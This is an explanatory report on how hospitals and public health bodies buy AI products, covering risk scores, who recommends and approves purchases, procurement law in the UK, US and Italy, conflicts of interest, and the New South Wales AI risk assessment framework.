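# Human-in-the-loop decision support when health services buy AI: who makes the recommendation and how it is justified

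## What is decided when a health service buys AI, and what a score contributes

Hospitals and other health services buy artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will get worse, draft consultation notes and help with back-office work. Before buying a system, a health service has to judge what harm the system could do, whether the evidence for it is sound and whether the company selling it will last. Buyers increasingly base part of that judgement on a scoring tool, which can be a questionnaire, a formula or an AI model that rates the purchase with a number or a level. Here, human-in-the-loop decision support means that the tool supplies a rating and a person decides what to do about it.

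### From a need to a working product

A purchase should begin with a problem. In *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, written for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, Joshi and Cushnan (2020) start by asking whether AI is the right answer. They ask whether there is a large body of data to learn from, whether people would struggle to do the analysis by hand, and whether anyone could test the output against known facts. If not, they suggest that something simpler may be enough.

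A hospital whose doctors lose hours to typing might consider an ambient scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. In *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), NHS England put the possible saving at two or three minutes per consultation. Whether this hospital would save that much depends on how long its notes take now. In *Planning the Procurement*, Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, recommends that buyers measure current working time as a baseline for later comparison.

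The hospital then searches the market to find out which products exist, who sells them and what they cost to run. The licence fee is a poor guide to running costs. *Your procurement path*, a guide from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), gives the hypothetical example of a sepsis prediction tool with a licence of $150,000 a year and a first-year cost of more than $800,000, once the buyer has paid for integration, data cleaning, staff and training.

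The hospital then decides how to approach suppliers. In a tender, it publishes its requirements and invites bids. In a direct award, it gives the contract to a chosen supplier without a competition, which UK law permits only in set circumstances, such as when a competition has produced no suitable bid. These rules also apply to free trials. As Joshi and Cushnan point out, any contract with a supplier counts as procurement even if the hospital pays nothing, and a hospital that builds its clinics around a free product may find it hard to hold an open competition afterwards.

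Next, an analyst, who examines the evidence and drafts the advice, evaluates the product's certification, clinical evidence, data handling and fit with the hospital's other systems. Helsedirektoratet advises buyers to consider whether they need their own clinical validation, which can range from a test on a small sample of local data to a randomised trial, and to consider a pilot before wider use. The analyst then makes a recommendation, and if someone with authority approves it, the parties sign and the hospital starts using the product. Procurement continues after signing, since section 1 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* defines it as the award, entry into and management of a contract. The Act also counts termination before award as part of procurement, so a hospital can withdraw late in the process.

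### What a place on a supplier list proves

Most NHS buyers use a framework agreement, a contract that admits a set of suppliers in advance and fixes the terms on which public bodies may later buy from them. Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* that about £25 billion of the £30 billion the NHS spends each year on third-party products and services goes through frameworks. The organisation that runs a framework, the framework host, usually divides it into lots by type of product or clinical area. Each purchase under the framework is a call-off contract.

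Digital Health News, in *NHS SBS launches £900m healthcare AI solutions framework* (2026), reported that NHS Shared Business Services, a company that buys on behalf of the NHS, had opened bidding for the framework in May 2026. It has eight lots, from radiology to predictive analytics, and awards are expected in March 2027. Marcus Baw, a GP and clinical safety officer, told the outlet that the framework was "free money for mega corporations". The £900 million is a ceiling, however. The UK government's *Guidance* on frameworks, updated in December 2024, explains that the figure is an estimate of the value of all future purchases under the framework, and that most frameworks do not commit anyone to buy.

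A supplier must meet minimum technical, data and digital standards to get onto an endorsed NHS framework, according to NHS England's *Procurement framework strategy recommendations*. This spares each hospital some repeated paperwork, but it does not show whether the product will work on that hospital's patients. Evans and colleagues, summarising a workshop of suppliers, clinicians, regulators and procurement staff, note that frameworks do not formally assess a technology's clinical and economic value, and that success in one setting does not guarantee success in another.

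The method of selection can provide even less information. If a buyer wants to award a contract without a competition and the framework has several suppliers, the framework must include an objective mechanism for choosing among them. The *Guidance* gives the example of a "taxi-rank", where suppliers receive contracts in rotation. Being next in the rotation is no evidence that a supplier suits the hospital. The buyer must still confirm that the framework covers this type of product and names the hospital as a permitted user, and that the supplier has not since become subject to exclusion. The framework cannot stop the buyer from asking the supplier for more information before awarding the contract.

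A registry is weaker still, though its publicity can make it sound stronger. In January 2026 NHS England urged NHS organisations to use a national registry of 19 scribe suppliers. The official notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, describes a list on which suppliers declare their own compliance and a central team makes "preliminary completion checks". It adds that the registry "is not a procurement mechanism". The registry's own page, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, leaves all assurance and decision-making to the local organisation. If an analyst writes "on the national registry" under the heading of safety, the entry shows only that the supplier completed the self-certification forms.

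### The product, the supplier and the scoring tool

People in purchasing meetings easily confuse the product, the supplier and the scoring tool. The product is the AI system that the health service may buy. The supplier is the company that sells it, which is sometimes only a reseller for the manufacturer. The buyer uses the scoring tool to rate the product, its use or its supplier. If the scoring tool is itself an AI model from an outside company, the hospital has two AI systems to be wary of, and a good reputation for one is not evidence that the other is reliable.

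A product such as a diagnostic model often returns a probability, between 0 and 1, that a patient has a condition. A risk score, by contrast, is the number or level that the scoring tool gives a proposed purchase, and a higher score means more risk. A risk tier is the band (low, moderate or high) in which a score or a review places the product.

### Three scores that measure different things

One kind of score rates the risk of the intended use, meaning the harm to patients if the product makes a mistake in the job the hospital wants it to do. The classes for medical devices, which rise from I through IIa and IIb to III, are based on this idea. The risk depends on the job as much as on the software. Some AI scribes only transcribe, while others also suggest clinical codes or identify referrals, and a mistaken referral suggestion can affect more of a patient's care than a misheard word. A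 hospital can lower this risk by switching functions off.

Another kind of score rates the supplier on whether it will stay in business for the length of the contract, has the legal and financial capacity to perform it, and can support what it sells. This matters more in AI than in most markets because, as Evans and colleagues report, most AI suppliers are small or medium-sized firms, which are more likely to be taken over, merge or fail.

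In a tender, the buyer gives each bid a merit score. The buyer sets and weights the award criteria in advance, then marks the bids against them. A bid that earns 8 out of 10 on a criterion worth 50% adds 40 points to its total out of 100. The contract goes to what the law calls the most advantageous tender. A high merit score is good, unlike a high risk score, so people can misread the two when a spreadsheet puts them in neighbouring columns.

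Supplier risk, risk in use and merit depend on different facts, so a low score on one is little guide to the others. A large, solvent company may sell a tool that decides which chest scans a radiologist sees first, in which case supplier risk is low but risk in use is high. A start-up with six months of cash may sell software that plans the cleaning rota, where supplier risk is high and risk in use is low. A merit score may not reflect either risk. The UK government's training manual on the Act, *Module 7* (2024), illustrates weighting with five criteria: technical solution, maintenance, programme, social value and innovation. The example is general, not specific to hospitals, but a bid could get full marks on all five without anyone having asked how the product's errors affect patients. The three still overlap, since a buyer can write safety evidence into the award criteria, and a supplier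 that goes bankrupt stops issuing the updates that kept its product safe.

A composite score is the sum or average of ratings on several dimensions, so it can turn one alarming rating and one reassuring rating into a "moderate" score. Some buyers guard against this with a critical-dimension rule, which places a product in the high tier if any one dimension is bad enough, whatever the average.

The law also limits how buyers can use a risk score. Buyers must publish their criteria and method of assessment, and in a competition under a framework they may judge proposals only on the criteria the host used to set it up, though they may refine them. A hospital that commissions a risk score halfway through a competition therefore cannot simply deduct it from a bidder's marks. Hospitals can use a score earlier, to decide what to ask for, or later, to decide whether to buy at all, since *Module 7*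 confirms that buyers keep a broad discretion to terminate before award.

### Recommendation, approval and contract award

A recommendation is reasoned advice to buy, buy with conditions, pilot or reject. Only approval commits the organisation, and it comes from the approver, the person or body with authority to accept or refuse the recommendation. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, a separate assurance laboratory at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tests higher-risk AI tools for performance, bias and unintended harm, then makes recommendations to the AI governance team.

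Awarding a contract is a legal step between the buyer and the supplier. Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023* explains that after a competitive tender in the UK, the buyer first sends bidders an assessment summary explaining why they won or lost, then publishes a contract award notice, which starts a mandatory standstill period, and only afterwards enters into the contract. For call-offs from a framework, the law still generally requires the notice, but not the summary or the standstill. The hospital's own decision record may then be the only full account of why it chose the product. This file holds the evidence, the score, the human judgements, the reasons and the signatures.

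### How much the buyer leaves to the score

Suppose a hospital's scoring tool rates every proposed purchase from 0 to 100, and the hospital sets a cutoff at 60. The hospital could apply the cutoff automatically, rejecting products above it and accepting those below it without human review. It could apply the cutoff unless someone objects, so that a product scoring 35 is approved if no one objects by a deadline. It could treat the score as advice to an analyst, who reads the evidence and may agree or disagree with it. Or it could use the score only to order the queue, so that the analyst reviews the highest-scoring products first but doesn't consider the score when making her decision.

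The arrangement with a right to object counts silence as agreement, when silence may only mean that everyone was busy, so the human oversight shown on an organisation chart may not have taken place. Sorting the queue may be the mildest use of a score, but only if the analyst reaches the end of the queue. If she never gets to the products scored in the 30s and the hospital buys them anyway, the score has determined those decisions. Similarly, when an organisation reserves close examination for higher-risk products, as Mount Sinai does, whoever or whatever assigns the risk label also determines which products are not examined in the laboratory.

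When the score is advice, people need a way to depart from it. An override is a recorded human decision to depart from the score or the tier it implies, in either direction. Escalation means sending the case to a body with more authority or expertise. It is often better than an override when the analyst distrusts the score but does not know the right answer.

The human in the loop here is involved in the purchase. The phrase more often refers to someone involved in care, and suppliers use it that way. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before it is used further. A doctor reviewing a note can catch a wrong dose, but she cannot tell from her own clinic that the product fails more often for patients with a particular accent, and she did not choose the product. The analyst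 will never see the note. The analyst should therefore test a supplier's assurance that "a clinician checks everything", because the checking adds work for the doctors whose workload the hospital bought the product to reduce.

### Too many products and too few reviewers

Reviewers are short of time. Inova, a health system in Virginia, told TechTarget that it had about 70 AI features in use and was adding 12 or more a month, enough to double the total within six months. Its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, said the volume was "starting to outpace our ability to deal with it by hand". Expertise is also scarce. Evans and colleagues describe buyers with little experience of purchasing AI and procurement teams that must run contracts under the old and new legislation at once. These accounts agree, but they are testimony from two large American organisations and one British workshop, and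 none includes a count of reviewer hours.

Automation helps with some of this. Inova and its software partner, Signal 1, built standard sets of measures that, by McManus's estimate, cover about 95% of what monitoring an AI application usually takes, and staff adjust the rest. The estimate is not independent, because Inova helped develop the software, and it concerns monitoring after deployment, not the decision to buy. Mount Sinai is comparing the same software with its existing checks before deciding how widely to use it. Its digital chief, Robbie Freeman, said the full process could not yet be automated.

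A risk score offers a similar saving at the point of purchase. It condenses a file that might take days to read and gives a non-specialist some of the tool designer's expertise. This saving also makes it tempting to follow the score without question. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias, but even an analyst without that bias has a reason to agree with the score. Agreeing takes a minute and rarely needs defending, while an override means reading the file, writing down a reason and signing it. As a result, a hospital whose policy describes the score as advice can end up treating it as the decision without anyone having chosen to do so.

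## Assigning who recommends, who approves and who can stop a purchase

A hospital that wants its score to remain advice has to decide, before the first product arrives, who produces the score, who turns it into a recommendation and who commits the money. One reason to separate scoring from approval is that a second analyst can check a product's risk score by entering the same questionnaire answers and seeing whether the result is the same. An approval can't be checked this way, because it is a decision by named people to accept the cost of the product, the work of installing it and the blame if it harms a patient.

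In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) make a similar distinction in their theory of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They separate the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. Software can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. In their account, accountability tends to stay where it is when an output takes a lot of work to verify, or when one organisation cannot easily shift responsibility for it to another. Both conditions plausibly hold for a hospital's risk score. Verifying it properly means reading the file, and patients who come to harm will hold the hospital responsible, whoever calculated the score. A hospital can therefore hire an outside company to calculate the score and still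 have to handle approval itself. Hydari and Muzaffar support their theory with argument and illustrations, not measurements.

### If the approver always follows the score

The distinction between recommending and approving looks weaker if the approver never disagrees. Suppose a scoring tool puts one product in 20 in the wrong tier, and an approver has accepted its tier 40 times in a row. On average, two of those 40 tiers would be wrong. If the errors are independent, there is about a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that all 40 were right, so the approver may have had no errors to catch. After 100 acceptances, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and the approver has almost certainly accepted at least one wrong tier.

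Her signature still commits the hospital, and she still has to answer for the purchase. In practice, though, her approval no longer adds anything to what the hospital knows about the risk, and the person who chose the cutoff has in effect been approving the purchases. Recommending and approving remain separate only if she would have refused on different evidence. That requires time to read the file, enough knowledge to notice a wrong rating and the authority to say no.

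An approver may also have a harmless reason for always agreeing with the risk score. The score covers only risk, but she must also consider the budget, the staff who will run the product and whether the hospital needs it. She could accept every risk tier and still refuse a third of the purchases. To tell whether her agreement is harmless, a hospital should record her view of the score separately from her decision on the purchase.

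Someone must also own the scoring tool's rules. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for what builds up when decision rules move from controlled systems into informal instructions to an AI agent, such as a prompt on how to rank suppliers. Such a rule may have no owner, version history or test record. A hospital that raises its cutoff score from 60 to 65 changes many future decisions, so the change needs a named approver as much as any single purchase does.

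### Norway's responsibility matrix

Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) suggests dividing the work with a RACI matrix, a table that gives each role a letter for each phase of a project. Its *Involve the right expertise* contains an example with 17 roles and six phases. Responsible people (R) do the work, and several can share it. The accountable party (A) has the final responsibility, and each phase can have only one. Consulted people (C) give their views before the final decision, and informed people (I) are only told about it afterwards.

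| Phase | Accountable | Doing the work | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem and assess whether AI is the solution | User or domain expert, such as a clinician | The same person | Subject specialist (such as radiation protection), ethics, legal, system manager, system owner |
| 2. Map the market | Project management | Project management, user, IT architect, analytical expert | Subject specialist, legal, privacy and security, procurement |
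| 3. Assess whether the organisation is ready | Project management | User, IT architect, subject specialist, data management | Ethics, legal, privacy and security, solution architect, operations, system manager, system owner |
| 4. Buy | System owner | Project management, subject specialist, privacy and security, procurement, solution architect | User, legal, data management, test lead, system manager |
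| 5. Install and check quality | Project management | Subject specialist, privacy and security, analytical expert | User, legal, data management, solution architect, operations, AI superuser |
| 6. Operate | System manager | Privacy and security, operations, AI superuser | User, subject specialist, ethics, legal, data management, analytical expert |

The accountable person changes four times. A clinician can be accountable for deciding that AI suits the problem, but she only gives an opinion on the purchase. The system owner, who comes from business management, has final responsibility for it. As long as these are two different people, the person who first asked for the product does not also approve it.

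Some of the roles in the matrix would be a poor fit for a hospital that uses a risk score. The analytical expert helps to survey the market in phase 2 but is only informed (I) in phase 4, despite being the person best placed to question a performance claim. Patients are never more than informed, and in the purchase phase neither they nor the ethics expert have any assigned role. Helsedirektoratet presents the matrix as an example, so a buyer can change it, and one obvious change is to give the analyst an R in phase 4.

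The matrix also has no letter for the power to stop a purchase. A lawyer marked C (consulted) can object to a contract, but the system owner can still go ahead.

### Sending the riskiest products to a committee

The Norwegian matrix assigns the same roles for every product. At Advocate Health, a large health system in the southeastern and midwestern United States, the decision-maker depends on the risk. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed the procedure there from a literature review, interviews and a design workshop, and describe it in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*.

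Every product has a business owner, the leader responsible for putting it into use. The owner of a clinical product must be a clinical leader. The owner fills in an intake form covering the problem, intended use, expected benefits, risks (including the worst case), evidence on how the product was developed and how well it performs, and any approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

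A data science reviewer then works through ten screening questions, such as whether the product could cause more than minor harm, whether it supports diagnosis or billing, and whether its users would struggle to understand how it reached its output. A product that passes all ten is low risk. The reviewer and the business owner examine any other product in more depth, calling in other experts as needed, and a single high-risk finding makes the product high risk.

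High-risk products go to the multidisciplinary AI Governance Committee, which can let a product proceed under high-risk conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or stop it because the risk to the organisation would be intolerable. If the committee accepts the risk and lets a product proceed, it may still need a cybersecurity review and financial approval from someone outside the committee.

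Reviewers have so far rated about half of the products as low risk. That figure measures how much work the screening saves, but a hospital would need follow-up data to know whether the ratings were correct.

The business owner's part in the review is a weakness. Wells and colleagues accept that her discussion with the data scientist may change the answers to the screening questions and return the product to low risk. This is sensible if she has cleared up a misunderstanding, but it also means that the person who wants the product can avoid committee review by persuading one data scientist. Wells and colleagues do want screeners to be able to reject requests that lack adequate documentation, so that screeners don't lose time searching for it themselves.

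FAIR-AI excludes physical medical devices with built-in AI, on the ground that the FDA already regulates them. It also excludes products in approved research where patients consent to the use of AI. A hospital that copies FAIR-AI should therefore also name the person who decides whether to buy a device such as a scanner with built-in AI.

Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust, a large teaching hospital group in England, has a standing AI board for a single department, radiology, which meets monthly (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026, *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*). Its members are radiologists, radiographers, clinical scientists, emergency and acute doctors, academic AI experts, managers, and IT and governance staff. The board works with a group of ten patients and members of the public.

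The board rates products on a scoring matrix and uses the total to decide which ones to examine more closely. Cairns and colleagues value the matrix partly because it preserves the reasons for past decisions when staff leave, but concede that parts of the scoring are subjective. They describe the board's role as aligning, overseeing and evaluating the adoption of AI. This description does not include signing contracts, so a hospital that sets up a similar board has to say separately who approves purchases. It should also say what patients' views can change. In Leeds, the patient group raised questions about data ownership and sharing data with companies, but nobody measured the group's effect on individual decisions.

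### How ten NHS networks chose AI for chest scans

Cairns et al. and Wells et al. describe systems they helped to build. Researchers from outside the buying organisations studied a much larger exercise in England. In July 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million fund to bring AI into the diagnosis of chest conditions, including lung cancer. The money went to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups that support scanning services. It covered 66 of England's 124 acute NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals.

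Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks between March and September 2024. They collected data from the network alone in seven cases, and also studied two trusts in each of the other three networks. They interviewed network teams, trust staff and suppliers (51 interviews), observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents, including the specifications and scoring summaries.

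Each network convened a panel to write a specification and judge the bids. Suppliers had to get onto a national framework before choosing where to bid. The networks received four to nine bids each, 6.6 on average. Panel members scored the bids independently before meeting to agree on the scores and pick a winner. This order mattered because some trusts already worked with AI suppliers, and their clinicians preferred a company they knew. Ramsay and colleagues concluded that independent scoring against the specification was important in getting a product that suited the whole network.

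However, scoring bids independently does not help panel members judge claims they lack the expertise to assess, such as claims about accuracy. Some panel members said they lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI and in their ability to tell the bids apart.

Suppliers sent large amounts of supporting paperwork, some of it very technical, which raised the risk that a reviewer would miss something important. Some networks responded by asking members to mark only the criteria in their own field. That reduces the reading, but fewer people mark each criterion, so one person's mistake is less likely to show up as a disagreement. Despite this paperwork, the bids contained little about the local setting. Some suppliers' diagrams of how the product would connect to hospital systems did not match the systems described in the specification. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own imaging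 systems could have helped.

Every panel had to consider equity, meaning whether the product would serve different groups of patients fairly. Interviewees said this did not generally change which product they chose, and some saw it as box-ticking. Requiring a panel to consider a concern does not give anyone the authority to act on it.

After the panels had chosen a product and the national programme's leaders had agreed, the networks still could not sign contracts on behalf of their NHS trusts, because the trusts are autonomous. Some networks appointed a lead trust to handle the contract, with a memorandum in which the other trusts committed to adopting it. In other networks, every trust did its own contracting. These processes delayed preparations by several weeks.

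Unsuccessful suppliers caused further delay by sending queries to all the networks, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Several network representatives had never dealt with such queries before. The national team offered guidance, but the networks and trusts had to handle the disputes with their own procurement and legal staff. A buyer should decide who will answer challenges before announcing the result, because the panel members who know the reasons for the decision also have clinical duties.

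The programme expected contracts by November 2023, but the three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts had the products in clinical use. Busy clinicians, local IT and separate safety approvals contributed to the delay, so the way the panels worked cannot be blamed for all of it.

Sixteen suppliers bid to the networks in the study, and only two won. The ten panels' judgements were not fully independent, because the networks used specification templates from the national team and shared documents and example questions with each other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the two products than ten independent judgements would be.

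The sample also has gaps. One of the two networks that did not take part was having serious difficulties with implementation, so the study probably missed one of the worst cases. The researchers interviewed mostly people close to the work and no patients, and they finished before they could measure any effect on care. The study provides good evidence of where authority and expertise were insufficient, but it cannot show that independent scoring leads to a better product.

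### Who must decide under public purchasing law

A public hospital cannot always choose who approves its purchases. In the United States, private health systems set their own rules, but federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and its large hospital network, buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). For competitive purchases that involve negotiation, FAR's *Subpart 15.3* (2026) makes the head of the agency responsible for supplier selection. The contracting officer makes the choice as the "source selection authority" (SSA), unless the agency head appoints someone else.

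The SSA must set up an evaluation team with legal, technical and other expertise, and consider any advisory panel's recommendations. The SSA may use other people's reports and analyses, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". An SSA who simply adopted the panel's ranking, or a tool's, would have trouble meeting that standard.

That wording comes from the codified text effective 13 March 2026, which many officials no longer use. In 2025 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began posting replacement text that agencies could adopt as "class deviations" from the codified rules. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all federal agencies have adopted them. In *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), the Department of Defense told its contracting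 officers to use the new Part 15 from 16 March 2026.

Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* compares the old and new tables of contents. The source selection decision moves from section 15.308 to 15.205, and the list of responsibilities from 15.303 to 15.201. The FAR Council proposed a permanent version on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October and no date for a final rule. An official who wants to rely on the independent-judgement requirement should therefore check whether section 15.205 of the text her agency has adopted still contains it.

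US law can require officials to consider a risk score but leave the decision to them. The Department of Defense, for example, requires its contracting officers, who make the award, to use the price-risk and supplier-risk assessments in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, "as a part of the award decision". But Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (October 2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI when they evaluate bids.

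Individual agencies add rules about how senior the decision-maker must be. At the Department of Commerce, under *Subpart 1315.3*, the contracting officer decides on competitive negotiated purchases below $10 million. From $10 million upwards, the head of the operating unit decides, and may delegate this only to a manager senior to the contracting officer. Price is a poor guide to clinical risk, because a sepsis prediction tool could cost well under $10 million and still affect every patient on a ward. A hospital that already has spending thresholds should add a second escalation route for products in the high tier, as FAIR-AI does.

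Article 30 of Italy's public contracts code, as enacted in 2023, encourages public buyers to automate their work where possible, including with AI. Companies have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The article also requires human input capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. A hospital manager with no time, training or access to the file would hardly be capable of refuting it. The US text, by contrast, starts with a human official and limits how far she can rely on others.

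### One approver, a committee or an outside reviewer

A single approver is quick, and everyone knows who signed. US federal policy favours giving decision-making authority and accountability together to the lowest level the law allows, according to the law firm Crowell's comparison of the old and new FAR Part 1. Relying on one approver fails when she lacks the expertise to question the recommendation, or has so many files that she signs whatever arrives. It also offers little protection if she is close to a supplier.

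A committee can bring together knowledge that no single person has. The NHS panels needed people who understood AI, clinical care, local IT and procurement. But membership does not guarantee competence, as the panel members' own doubts show. Committees can also be slow, and in some NHS trusts governance committees met so rarely that projects stalled waiting for sign-off. Because responsibility is shared, each member may assume that someone else has read the difficult appendix. If the committee keeps only its agreed score, nobody can later see how individual members disagreed, for example that its only radiologist gave the product 2 out of 10.

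An outside reviewer may have skills that a small hospital cannot afford, and may be free of local loyalties. The reviewer could be a larger hospital, a regional body or a state body such as the AI Review Committee in New South Wales, Australia. Wells and colleagues expect that smaller health systems will need regional partnerships to handle their high-risk products, but warn that relying only on other organisations' evaluations can introduce bias and conflicts of interest. An outsider may know little about the hospital's staffing and routines, which much of the risk depends on. If the product harms someone, the hospital cannot assume that the reviewer will share the blame.

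These options work better together. A panel can score and recommend, one named person can approve, and an outsider can examine the questions that the panel is not competent to judge. The US rules already include the first two steps. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Subpart 2015.3*, for example, the contracting officer selects an offer after reviewing the evaluation panel's recommendation. The case for combining all three rests on reasoning about how each part fails. Neither Ramsay and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues compared the results of different arrangements.

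### Conflicts of interest

The most common conflict of interest is personal rather than financial. The person who requests a product usually believes in it, has promised colleagues that it is coming and will look foolish if it does not arrive. Under FAIR-AI, the same person supplies the evidence and helps to set the risk tier. A hospital could still ask her for facts, since she knows the clinical problem best, but leave the tier to the data scientist and a clinician from another department.

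Existing relationships with suppliers are harder to deal with because people gain useful knowledge from them. A radiologist who has used a company's product for two years knows how often it crashes and how quickly the company answers the phone. She should declare the relationship, and the panel should treat what she says as evidence and ask the other bidders' customers the same questions. Her experience as a user is a reason for care in letting her score the bids, but a consultancy fee from the company or shares in it should rule her out.

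A hospital can itself have a conflict of interest. Leeds works with several AI companies, gives some of them access to de-identified scans under strict review, and lists research output supported by industry resources as a benefit. It is also evaluating a lung cancer prediction product from one company, Optellum, after deploying it for a study. This does not imply that its board favours its partners, and the partnerships give the hospital technical knowledge that most buyers lack. But a board that might have to reject a partner's product should include members who gain nothing from the partnership.

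Few experts have no competing interests. A co-author who provided clinical expertise to the NHS chest-diagnostics study declared that he owned shares in Optellum, had co-founded and chaired another company, and had advised the national health technology assessment body on AI for chest X-rays. A hospital that bans everyone with a connection may end up with a panel that understands none of the bids. It is more practical to collect declarations of interest before anyone sees the bids and then decide whether each person may advise, score or vote.

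The approver needs the same scrutiny. The codified FAR text forbids officials to favour one bidder over another, but the proposed rewrite would give contracting officers more discretion. According to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026), an officer could negotiate more than once with one bidder without doing the same for the others. The officer may have good reasons to negotiate again, but outsiders would find it harder to distinguish those reasons from favouritism.

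### The power to stop

An approver can refuse a purchase, but by the time it reaches her, the hospital may have worked on it for months, and refusing it would waste that work. Other people therefore need the power to stop a purchase earlier, on grounds within their own expertise. In FAIR-AI, the screener can reject an incomplete request, and the governance committee can stop a high-risk product. Under the codified FAR text, the SSA can also stop a purchase late in the process by rejecting all proposals, if that is in the government's best interest.

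In the NHS programme, the points at which a purchase could be stopped were partly accidental. After a network had chosen a product, each trust still had to approve it for information governance and patient safety. Trusts had different forms and meeting structures, and many were unwilling or unable to process paperwork in another trust's format, so a product could be stopped by its paperwork even if no one had found a fault in it. One trust avoided this by having its clinical safety officer assess the hazard documents in an extended project meeting, which sped up approval without removing the check.

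A hospital should write down who can stop a purchase, on what grounds and what would allow it to continue. The information governance lead might halt the purchase of an AI scribe until the supplier shows where it stores the recordings. The clinical safety officer might halt it until someone has tested the product on patients with strong regional accents. If the business owner thinks either stop is unreasonable, she can escalate the dispute to an executive who did not sponsor the purchase. That executive can lift the stop but must personally sign the decision.

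## How an automated risk score is calculated

To decide how far to trust a risk score, an approver needs to know how the scoring tool produced it. Some governments publish enough about their tools to show this. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) combines fixed rules with a points total. Canada's federal government adds up points and allows one deduction for safeguards. Researchers have also built evaluators that are harder to check, in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read about a supplier and write an assessment.

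### Sixteen questions in New South Wales

State agencies in NSW must apply the AI Assessment Framework when they design, buy or use a system that contains AI. NSW Health, the state's public health system, says the rule dates from March 2022 and covers its own organisations. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*, state auditors found gaps in the AI risk assessments of Revenue NSW, the agency that collects fines.

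The state has since redesigned the framework. In *AI for public servants*, an interview on the website of the state agency Digital NSW, Daniel Ward of the Office for AI said that the old assessment could take more than 40 hours and that agencies had to rate their own risk. In the new version, agencies only answer questions, and built-in logic calculates the risk level. Ward said this takes 15 minutes, while the NSW Government's launch statement, *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, promised less than 30.

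Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024) is an Excel workbook. Staff first confirm that the right experts are involved, then record what the system does and which officer is responsible for it. They then answer 16 questions on matters such as how much the system does without a person, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. The workbook converts the answers into an overall risk level and a list of compulsory checks.

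The questions are based on a distinction between two kinds of risk. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that helped with the redesign, defines intrinsic risk as the risk that exists whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the job. For example, a missed lung cancer harms the patient whether software or a person missed it. CSIRO lists three dimensions of intrinsic risk: the purpose and field of use, whether the harm is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

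Design risk comes from choices about how to build and run the system. Its seven dimensions are autonomy and human override, data sensitivity, the means of correcting mistakes, the maturity of the system, control and transparency, security, and how directly the output leads to a decision. A hospital considering software that flags suspicious chest X-rays can avoid the intrinsic risk only by not buying it. If it does buy the software, it can lower the design risk, for example by having a radiologist read every scan whether or not the software flags it.

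CSIRO made the split so that people could answer the questions they know about. Clinicians can judge whether the hospital should use AI for this job at all, and technical staff can work on making it safer. The designers also asked about the conditions that create the risk, rather than whether an agency has a particular safeguard in place. A supplier therefore gains less by pointing to a policy document that nobody follows.

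The two official accounts differ slightly on what the 16 questions measure. Ward describes the resulting risk level as intrinsic risk, before mitigations are considered, but he lists autonomy among the topics, and CSIRO counts autonomy as design. The level therefore seems to combine intrinsic risk and design. An analyst would be safer describing it as the risk of this product as configured, before any extra safeguards.

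The risk level reflects only how the AI is used, since none of CSIRO's ten dimensions covers the supplier's finances. Ward said the Office for AI plans to add more guidance on procurement.

### Four layers of rules and points

CSIRO gives a practical reason for not relying on one method. Fixed rules treat like cases alike but can miss the context, while a points total gives inconsistent results if the designers set its thresholds badly. The framework therefore has four layers:

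1. The intrinsic-risk layer picks out uses that are dangerous in themselves. Anything that inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or could do irreversible harm, counts as high risk by default.
2. The pattern-matching layer looks for dangerous combinations of answers, such as sensitive data in a system that gives people no way to challenge the result.
3. The safety-net layer catches high risks that the first two may have missed, and picks up new patterns of design risk.
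4. The score-based layer adds up points, classifies the total and compares the result with the earlier layers. A mismatch marks an unusual case.

A list of 32 critical uses, which includes health diagnosis, supplements the questions.

Suppose a hospital wants software that suggests a diagnosis from a photograph of a patient's skin. Diagnosis is on the critical list, and the health setting makes the use high risk by default, so the rules put the product in a high tier before anyone counts points. The product may still score low on points, perhaps because a dermatologist makes every decision and the photographs stay on the hospital's own servers. The analyst should record this mismatch in the file so the approver can see that the risk comes from the task and that the design is fairly cautious.

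CSIRO's account doesn't give the points for each answer or the thresholds. Recalculating a risk level requires the Excel file, which Digital NSW offers for download.

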